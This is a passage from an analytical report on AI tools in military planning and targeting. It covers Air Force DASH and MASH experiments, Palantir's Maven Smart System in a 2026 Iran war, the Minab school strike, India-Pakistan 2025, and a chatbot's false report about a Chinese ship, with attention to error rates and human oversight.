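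Henley doesn't give the number of trials or the scores of the other six tools. The air force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, but the published accounts don't identify the judges or define "viable". No full public report of the experiment seems to exist. The published speeds are also slightly inconsistent, since Ohlund called the software "up to 90% faster", while a cut from 19 minutes to under one is about 95%.

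In an interview with Breaking Defense, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of new material, including tables of missiles and jammers, and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The software received the same material, but the developers of the best tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. The time of under a minute presumably excludes that work, and in a war the data would keep changing.

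The human score also seems to depend heavily on the task. Officials said that in DASH 2, which tested the simpler task of choosing weapons, the software was about as accurate as people and roughly 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. That suggests people scored well above 48% on that task.

DASH 3 is fairly good evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform overloaded crews on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence that it can outperform experienced planners doing their usual work. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

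### Plans that are nearly right

Two months after DASH 2, General Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which can stop the weapon from detecting its target. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left the programmers no time to include every factor and check.

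Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that these subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones, such as sending tanks on an air mission. Anyone would reject the tanks, but in the infrared plan the weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it, the target is within range, and the attack would work on a clear day. Nothing in the plan shows that weather was left out, so to find the fault a reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target, know the weather there at the time of the attack, and think to connect the two.

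The people reviewing the plans may not know enough to check them. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that DASH 2 had shown him options from other services that he would not have considered, but that he lacked the training to make full use of those services' systems. The software is therefore most helpful in the areas where its user is least able to check it. In DASH 3, people who could not remember the missile tables well enough to write a plan would also have struggled to spot a wrong number in someone else's plan.

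Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the air force's battle-management programmes, has proposed limiting the software to narrow tasks. People would then still have a good sense of what the answer should look like, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The proposal is sensible, but the experiments have been moving towards larger tasks that involve several services.

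A tool that is usually right can be harder to supervise, as with Patriot. If 97% of plans are sound, a reviewer will see about 32 good ones for every bad one. Henley reports that the operators in DASH 3 came to trust the software more as the experiment went on. One of them, a lieutenant, called some of its output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Treating plans this way is reasonable if the operator has time to do the other 20%. It is unknown whether the operators also got better at recognising bad plans.

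DASH 3 also left the weather problem unresolved. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced events such as airfield closures and delays. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail to account for the weather.

### Reviewing 6,000 plans

Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each plan would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. If 3% of those plans were unsound, the person would have to find more than 180 of them.

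That 3% error rate comes from the best tool in DASH 3, which had a different task. One DASH 2 tool had a reported validity of 70%, which implies an error rate of 30%, although Ohlund said a single fix would have raised its validity above 90%. It's unclear whether this was one of the two tools that produced 6,000 solutions. If it was, about 1,800 of them were unsound.

People may not need to read every plan, because the tools ranked their options by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the current situation, and often gave reasons. Reading the top three for each of 20 problems means checking 60 plans, which takes an hour. This makes the volume manageable, but the quality of the decision then depends on the ranking. An overall viability rate of 97% doesn't show whether the unsound 3% are at the bottom of the list, where they do no harm, or at the top.

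Unworkable plans could easily rank at the top. If the infrared weapon is on the nearest aircraft and costs less than the alternatives, software that ignores cloud will put the plan using that weapon ahead of slower, more expensive plans that would work.

The table shows a middle case, in which the ranking neither favours nor penalises unsound plans, so the top-ranked plan is as likely to be unsound as any other. It assumes that a commander accepts the top-ranked plan for each of 20 problems and that errors in different problems are independent.

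| Share of plans unsound | Where the rate comes from | Unsound plans in 6,000 | Chance that at least one of 20 top-ranked plans is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Best tool in DASH 3 | 180 | 46% |
| 10% | One DASH 2 tool, roughly, if fixed | 600 | 88% |
| 30% | The same DASH 2 tool as tested | 1,800 | 99.9% |

In practice the errors would often occur in clusters. A tool that does not account for cloud might make errors in most of its plans on an overcast day and in none on a clear day.

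Software could help check the plans, for instance by comparing each one with the weather forecast, but it would catch only the faults somebody had anticipated. To find the rest, a commander needs people with time to look for what is missing, and planning software can take up that time. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a military exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, grew to an average of 20 once the staff used an AI model. The author considers this a gain in depth, but it also gave readers nearly seven times as much to read.

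### Linked tools: MASH and the latest DASH round

In May 2026 the air force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third added the supporting forces needed to carry it out. Different companies could supply the tools because the Air Force Research Laboratory had written software that passed data between them.

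Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of the three steps is right 97% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three are right 91% of the time (0.97³). This falls to 73% if each step is right 90% of the time, and to 34% at 70%.

The air force has not published a viability figure for MASH. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed a large gain in speed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task the week before, and could do five or six in that time with the software. This five- or sixfold gain is one person's estimate after a week of practice. It covers the whole job and not just the seconds in which the software generates plans, which makes it more useful to a commander and may explain why it is far below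 the 400-fold gain in DASH 2.

The operators in MASH evaluated the software with its developers sitting directly behind them. This let the developers fix faults quickly, but it also meant the test was not independent.

The latest DASH round took place in July 2026. Its teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. The article, by Henley, also reports that software measured every trial, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed participants the results. The Air Force therefore has the kind of figures missing from the public account of DASH 3, but its September announcement gave none for speed or viability.

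### COA-GPT and a Chinese claim

Research on using general-purpose models for this work began earlier. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a system they built at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave the model extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and every unit's position. Within seconds it proposed several plans, each with an order for every friendly unit. A person could choose one and ask for changes in ordinary language.

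COA-GPT's developers tested it in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, where the friendly force had to cross a river and destroy the enemy. They report that it produced sound plans faster than a human expert or programs that had learned by trial and error. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or forced back across. Under these rules, a decision to stop at the river could never score well. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) warns against relying too heavily on such measures and recalls the "body count" that American officials used as a sign of progress in Vietnam.

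COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), which presents it as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

In May 2025, a team led by Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University in China said its system, based on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, could work through 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team said human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. Reuters said in a report published in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify this.

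The comparison's figure for human planners is hard to believe, because getting through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would leave them about 17 seconds for each, without sleep. It is also unclear whether the system assessed the scenarios, as Reuters reported, or generated them, as Defense Mirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) reported. Neither would show that it can write 10,000 good plans, because a scenario is a situation in which to test a plan. The claim is reasonable evidence that Chinese researchers are working on the problem, but not of how well their system performs or whether the Chinese armed forces use it.

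### The enemy's reaction

In the COA-GPT test, the game's built-in software controlled the enemy. The enemy's ground units moved to fixed positions by the river crossings and fired on anything within range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol. The enemy could not retreat, call for help, attack elsewhere or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

The DASH scenarios had an opposing side too, but the published results cover speed, the number of options and whether the plans were valid, which don't show how a real government might respond. A strike on the coastal radar station in the strait would presumably count as valid, whatever its nuclear role. The July 2026 round focused on game theory, but the air force hasn't said how it represented the opponent or whether the opponent could escalate. Researchers have studied escalation separately, in simulated crises where language models chose what a state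 would do.

The experiments also do not show whether commanders would use the time they save to think or to carry out more strikes. After DASH 2, Ohlund welcomed the option to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". Each strike might make sense on its own, but together they could look to the enemy like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

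## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

The DASH tools planned imaginary missions, whereas American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help find and strike thousands of targets in the war with Iran. The system was already in service when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Nearly everything known about its performance comes from the Pentagon, Palantir or people who have worked with them, and far more of it concerns speed than accuracy.

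### From drone video to targeting

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The project used computer-vision software to pick out objects of interest so that analysts could look at those parts first. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026). Palantir took its place.

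Analysts still had to gather data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said this took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis. Someone then had to find out which aircraft or launcher could reach the target. Palantir's software put all of this on one map. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, took in 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which CSIS draws on.

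Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) and CSIS describe the steps. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target in an image. The user clicks the box to record a detection and sends it to the next stage, where Maven compares available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then proposes courses of action. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Stanley said this work once required eight or nine systems and, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, took hours.

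| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Finding and labelling objects in video and satellite images | Single-purpose computer vision |
| Putting radar, imagery, intercepts and troop positions on one map | Data-integration software |
| Ranking aircraft and weapons for a target | Single-purpose recommendation software |
| Answering questions, reading documents, looking for patterns across many detections | General-purpose language model |
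| Approving the target and ordering the strike | A person |

### What the language model added

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Maven then used Claude for its language functions, including during the Iran war. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over a contract dispute and is turning to other companies' models.

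Many of the documented uses are clerical. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, build assistants for particular jobs, and look up which intelligence they may share with which ally. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), but they don't say how much of that goes through a language model.

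Other uses are closer to the decision to strike. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models, and can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. A claim about what a truck's commander intends is much harder to check than a box drawn around the truck, which an analyst can verify by looking at the picture. In the MA-Bench tests, language models did far worse on unstated judgements than on stated facts.

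Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and, after an attack, turn damage reports into a new list within minutes. He doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the older software, which could do some of the ranking on its own. No public evidence shows whether Claude proposed any particular target in Iran.

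### The decision to make Maven permanent

On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget with steadier funding. His memo moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office and put the army in charge of future contracts. It gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September, but allowed them to adjust the timetable if a task would disrupt the service. Emelia Probasco of CSET told DefenseScoop that the timetable felt aggressive for a system that had grown so fast.

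It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as due by the end of the fiscal year. On 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year, the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves, but neither Terrill nor Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the wider transition was complete. The new licences expand Maven's use further, but it had already grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September.

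The Pentagon planned to spend $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the programme that pays for Maven licences and related software, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). It has asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, including $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. According to the budget documents, the money will also "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards". That wording suggests that at least some of those standards did not exist while American forces were using Maven in Iran.

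### A thousand targets in a day

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The United States did not sustain that rate.

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds | CSIS |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | Defense Department officials, in Terrill |
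| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | The White House, in Klare |

If these rounded totals are about right, the daily number fell by two-thirds after the first day, to between 320 and 340. Pigman reports that CSIS estimated 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

The 86-second interval between strikes does not measure how long it took to find a target or how long one person had to check it. A country that chooses when to start a war can spend months preparing its first targets, and many people can work in parallel. If 20 officers had shared the first day's targets and worked without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. With five officers, each would have had about seven. The official figures omit how many people reviewed the targets and how long they took, which would be more useful for judging human control than the interval between strikes.

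Officials give Maven different amounts of credit. Stanley said it had helped the military strike all 13,000 targets. Defense Department officials cited by Terrill say they used it to identify and bomb the first 2,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds. "Helped" could mean that the software found a hidden launcher, or that it showed which aircraft was nearest to a known airbase.

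The larger claims come from people outside the chain of command. Alex Karp argued that a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Palantir, where he is chief executive, sells such a system. CSIS describes the first day of strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier count for comparison. It also repeats a claim from an anonymous official in Manson's book that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The number of targets a force can strike also depends on its supply of aircraft and missiles and on the enemy's air defenses, so a count of strikes can't isolate the effect of the software.

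In CSIS's most specific comparison, a cell of about 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If that assessment is right, Maven allows far fewer staff to do the same work, though the smaller cell was not tested in a war. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who saw Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

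### How accurate Maven is

The best-known accuracy figures are from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow, which hides outlines and changes contrast. This is a typical failure of a trained classifier in conditions unlike those in its training data.

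These figures are now old. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no newer recognition rate, and the figures it repeats from Manson's book cover only speed and the number of data sources. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman's news agency, Agence France-Presse, how Maven had performed in Iran. No accuracy rate for the war appears to be public, and no independent body seems to have verified the older figures.

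Even a reliable recognition rate would not measure how often the software labels harmless objects as targets. Suppose Maven scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. If it recognises 60% of the launchers, it finds 12. If it also mistakes 2% of the other 980 vehicles for launchers, it marks about 20 of those. Only 12 of the 32 marked vehicles, or 38%, are then launchers. (The numbers of vehicles and the 2% are invented.) The system's accuracy depends on an analyst rejecting the other 20, and a shortage of time affects that step most.

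Recognising an object also does not establish that it is a lawful target. Software can correctly locate a building listed in a database even if the database is wrong about who is inside.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Pigman reports that Iran said the attack killed 168 children, so it is unclear whether 168 is the total or only the children. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* puts the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children, while its *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* puts it at 155 children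 and staff.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

US military investigators concluded that American forces had probably carried out the strike. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building had long been in civilian use. The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought the error "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed "human error in wartime".

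In his account of the assessment, Klare also says that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he calls AI's role in the strike unclear and thinks the most likely cause was a human failure to update the maps. The Pentagon had not released its findings by mid-September, so outsiders can't check which reading the evidence supports. The officials who spoke to the New York Times may have been right, but they worked for a government that had just made Maven a permanent programme.

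Critics worry that fast software can carry an old error through to a strike because nobody has time to question it, a concern that doesn't depend on a classifier having mistaken a school for a barracks. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". This could plausibly explain how the outdated entry survived on the busiest day of the campaign. But the evidence for this explanation is general rather than specific to this strike, and a rushed officer working from a paper list could have made the same mistake.

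Another possible explanation, which has little to do with software, is that the Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm had been weakened. A review in May by the department's inspector general found that the programme had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that a senior committee meant to steer the work had stopped meeting. With fewer people assigned to look for civilians near a target, an old map is more likely to go unnoticed, whether a person or software drew up the target list.

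More than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The target's file could settle much of this, because it should show when the site entered the database, whether a person or the software put it on the strike list, when anyone last examined a recent image, and who approved the strike. It is established that the Minab strike was a targeting error, but AI's contribution will remain unknown until the Pentagon releases that information.

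Software might even have prevented the strike. The wall had been visible from space for about ten years, and a single-purpose program that compares old and new images could have flagged it for a person to investigate.

The campaign's pace matters because striking more targets leads to more errors. If one target file in 1,000 is materially out of date, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include about 13 such errors. At one in 100, it would include about 130. A slower campaign with the same error rate would reach fewer of the outdated files and give staff more time to correct the rest.

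### The Washington hearing of September 2026

Congress took up the subject again on 16 September, when five witnesses appeared before the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. In its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission asked whether existing law could deal with military AI, but much of the testimony was about whether the people who approve strikes still control them. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person who presses the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

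The commission opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, celebrating his wedding. A computer-vision system could have correctly identified the gun and the car but missed the reason not to shoot.

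Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent, if any, the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He wanted reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. He also cautioned against blaming AI for everything. The software works within whatever level of civilian harm commanders decide is acceptable.

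Such reviews may be difficult. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, explained that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, and that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards why a complex system made a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed the more modest step of adding information on AI to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. The law doesn't specifically require those reports to include whether AI contributed to an incident. The added information would not explain any single recommendation, but over several years it could show whether strikes that relied on AI went wrong more or less often than others.

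### Whether fast targeting shortened or widened the war

The military argument for speed is that Iran could not rebuild its defences as quickly as American forces destroyed them. Speed could shorten a war if the enemy gives up when it can no longer fight effectively. But after three weeks, American forces were still striking hundreds of targets a day. The number of targets destroyed is also a poor measure of progress towards a settlement, as the body counts of the Vietnam war showed.

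Stanley told a conference in September that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last and must prepare its supplies for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that he also said the war had shown the need to track munitions better. If software proposes targets faster than factories replace missiles, the stock of missiles limits the pace of strikes.

The opposite concern is that speed can widen a war. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine divides the decision between a legal adviser, who considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser, who considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, or split a coalition. No fixed rule can determine whether forces should strike, and the targeting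 formula in the strait left out this same consideration.

The target list in Iran included 1,450 targets in the industrial base. A force with a fast targeting system may be tempted to move on to factories once it has hit the radars, but commanders may have planned those strikes from the start. No public evidence shows that a recommendation from Maven drew another country into the war or provoked a particular Iranian response, and there is no good evidence that the system shortened the war. Showing either would require a credible estimate of how the campaign would have gone without Maven, and nobody has published one.

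The war is also an incomplete guide to a conflict between nuclear-armed states. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders could not fear losing them or threaten to use them. The United States could attack command posts and air defences without risking Iranian nuclear retaliation. Against Russia or China, that risk might have led Washington to strike far fewer targets or to stay out of the war.

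The White House count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. In a nuclear-armed state, some sites of both kinds could be entangled with nuclear forces. If one in 100 of those 3,500 sites had a nuclear role unknown to the attacker, a similar campaign would hit 35 of them. An outdated file could omit a site's nuclear role as easily as it could omit the presence of a school, for example if a command post that once served an infantry division had since been given to a missile brigade. At the pace of the first day, the other side might have only hours to decide whether the strikes on its command posts were the start of an attempt to disarm it.

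Forces that face nuclear-armed states already use Maven. NATO bought it for its military headquarters in Europe in 2025 and announced in June that it was fully operational, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Poland is buying it too, as Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports. NORAD, whose screens showed false Soviet attacks in 1979, also uses Maven. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that NORAD and US Northern Command hoped to expand its use in homeland defence. No public account links Maven to launching nuclear weapons or describes it as part of the missile-warning system.

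Other governments have also heard American officials advertise the results in Iran, which Stanley called "magic on the battlefield". Geist and Lohn argued that tracking software can frighten a nuclear-armed state merely by seeming capable. A government in Beijing or Pyongyang that hears about 13,000 targets in 38 days, but no error rate, has reason to assume that Maven could also find its mobile missiles, even though most of the targets in Iran may have been buildings.

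## Two confrontations between nuclear-armed states: India and Pakistan in 2025, a Chinese ship in 2026

India and Pakistan, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons. In May 2025 they fought for four days with missiles, drones and fighter aircraft. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a ship from China, also a nuclear-armed state, because of a false intelligence report. The software that the Indian army says helped it in 2025 was mostly single-purpose, whereas the false report about the ship came from a general-purpose chatbot.

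### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing them, which Pakistan denied. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Its government called the strikes "non-escalatory" and said they had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Pakistani fighters shot down Indian aircraft that night. Both sides then sent drones across the border, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases and Pakistan struck Indian bases. The two armies agreed that afternoon to stop fighting.

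Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the fighting, said in October 2025 that the army had used more than 20 applications, some of them AI-based, to sort intercepted radar and radio emissions, assess threats, forecast the weather for artillery and build a common picture of the battlefield. Part of that picture came from Sanjay, a surveillance network that India's defence ministry had presented in January. The ministry said Sanjay checks reports from ground and aerial sensors, removes duplicates and combines the rest, which should prevent some of the double counting that misled the navy in the strait. But the ministry planned to introduce Sanjay in stages between March and October, so many units probably did not have it in May.

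Indian press reports of Sahni's remarks gave an accuracy of 94%, but it is unclear what the army counted. The figure could be the share of intercepted signals that the software matched to the right type of radar, of targets it located correctly, or of strikes that hit. If it refers to signals, software that labelled 200 transmitters would have got 12 wrong, and the percentage would be the same whether those 12 were field radios or the radars of a missile unit with a nuclear role.

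India's government made a stronger claim about Akashteer, the army's automated air-defence network, saying it had stopped every incoming projectile on the night of 9 May. But Indian military spokeswomen had already acknowledged limited damage to several air bases. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the government's claim covered only part of the attack, and the discrepancy is a reason to treat the 94% figure cautiously too.

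Pakistani officials told Reuters that their air force had linked sensors in the air, on the ground and in space. A Pakistani-built data link passed the radar picture from a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft to Chinese-made J-10 fighters, so the fighters could keep their own radars off and be harder to detect. This sensor fusion and networking may not have involved machine learning. Indian officials told Reuters that their pilots had underestimated the range of the J-10's missiles and thought they were at a safe distance. That was an intelligence error made by people, and software that calculated safe distances from the same wrong range would have repeated it.

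Outsiders have confirmed some of the results. US officials told Reuters that a J-10 had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, and General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, later admitted losses without giving a number. Commercial satellite images showed damage at several Pakistani air bases. None of this shows what the software contributed, because the damage would look the same whether a program or a person chose the aiming point. No independent check of either side's software appears to be public.

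### Political limits and the choice of targets

An order from India's leaders seems to have shaped the first night more than any software did. Captain Shiv Kumar, India's defence attaché in Indonesia, told a seminar in June 2025 that India had lost aircraft because its political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistani military sites and air defences. The Indian embassy said the press had taken him out of context. If he was broadly right, the leaders accepted more risk to their pilots to keep the conflict small, and widened the list of targets after the first night.

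India and Pakistan had a similar crisis in 2019, without most of these tools. After a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, India bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated from the air the next day and shot down an Indian fighter, and the crisis eased when it returned the captured pilot. The 2025 fighting escalated much further. By then India and Pakistan also had more drones and longer-range weapons, and the Indian government had promised its voters a harsh response, so the difference cannot be attributed to software.

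Better sensor fusion might have limited the damage by helping India hit the buildings it chose and spare others. It might equally have made attacks on air bases look more feasible. Both explanations are guesses, because officials have not publicly described a target that leaders approved or rejected because of a program's recommendation.

The most dangerous moment probably came on 10 May, when the bases India struck included Nur Khan, which is near the capital, Islamabad, and the headquarters of the division that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. His figure is a politician's estimate, but the problem is real, because radar can measure a missile's speed and path but cannot show what is in its warhead.

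Pakistan's military announced that morning that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place. Chauhan and his Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, both said afterwards that neither side had moved towards using nuclear weapons. Mirza added that he could not rule out a miscalculation in a future crisis.

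### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

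Their account rests on four unnamed people, who did not all describe the same things. *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截 知情人士：差點開戰*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the clearest breakdown of who said what. All four said the military had moved quickly to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Many news outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN's reporting, so their stories don't confirm it.

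Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list), which US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had produced. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely and discovered that AI had been used and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

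| Step | What happened | Where the responsibility lies |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the manifest | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The model, perhaps misled by the question or the data |
| Review of the answer | The analyst did not catch the error | The analyst |
| Writing of the report | AI put an unchecked answer into a trusted format | The analyst, and an organisation that let it through |
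| Response to the report | Forces prepared to board before anyone found the error | The organisation |
| Check before the operation | Officials examined the evidence and stopped | People in the organisation, whose check worked |

### The chatbot's error

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that the chatbot invented the cargo details, but the known facts don't establish that. The chatbot may have made up an item that was not on the manifest, or it may have read a real item correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. Vacuum pumps, for example, are used in uranium enrichment plants, but far more often in laboratories and factories. Anyone with the manifest could have spotted an invented item in minutes, but catching a misjudged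 pump might have required a specialist in nuclear technology.

The fusion software in the strait could not have made this mistake, because it had no way to answer a question about cargo. A general-purpose model will usually produce an answer to any question, even when nobody has collected adequate evidence. Its answer can cite both public records and secret intercepts, which gives the impression that two sources agree, even if neither mentions nuclear weapons and the model made the connection itself.

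Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst chose that evidence. Most say the chatbot combined the public and secret material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the mixture into it. If the chatbot searched government databases itself, it may have retrieved intercepts that had nothing to do with the ship. If the analyst supplied the material, a person had already decided that it belonged together and, if the chatbot was a public tool, had also put secret intelligence into a commercial system.

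CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

### The analyst and the organisation

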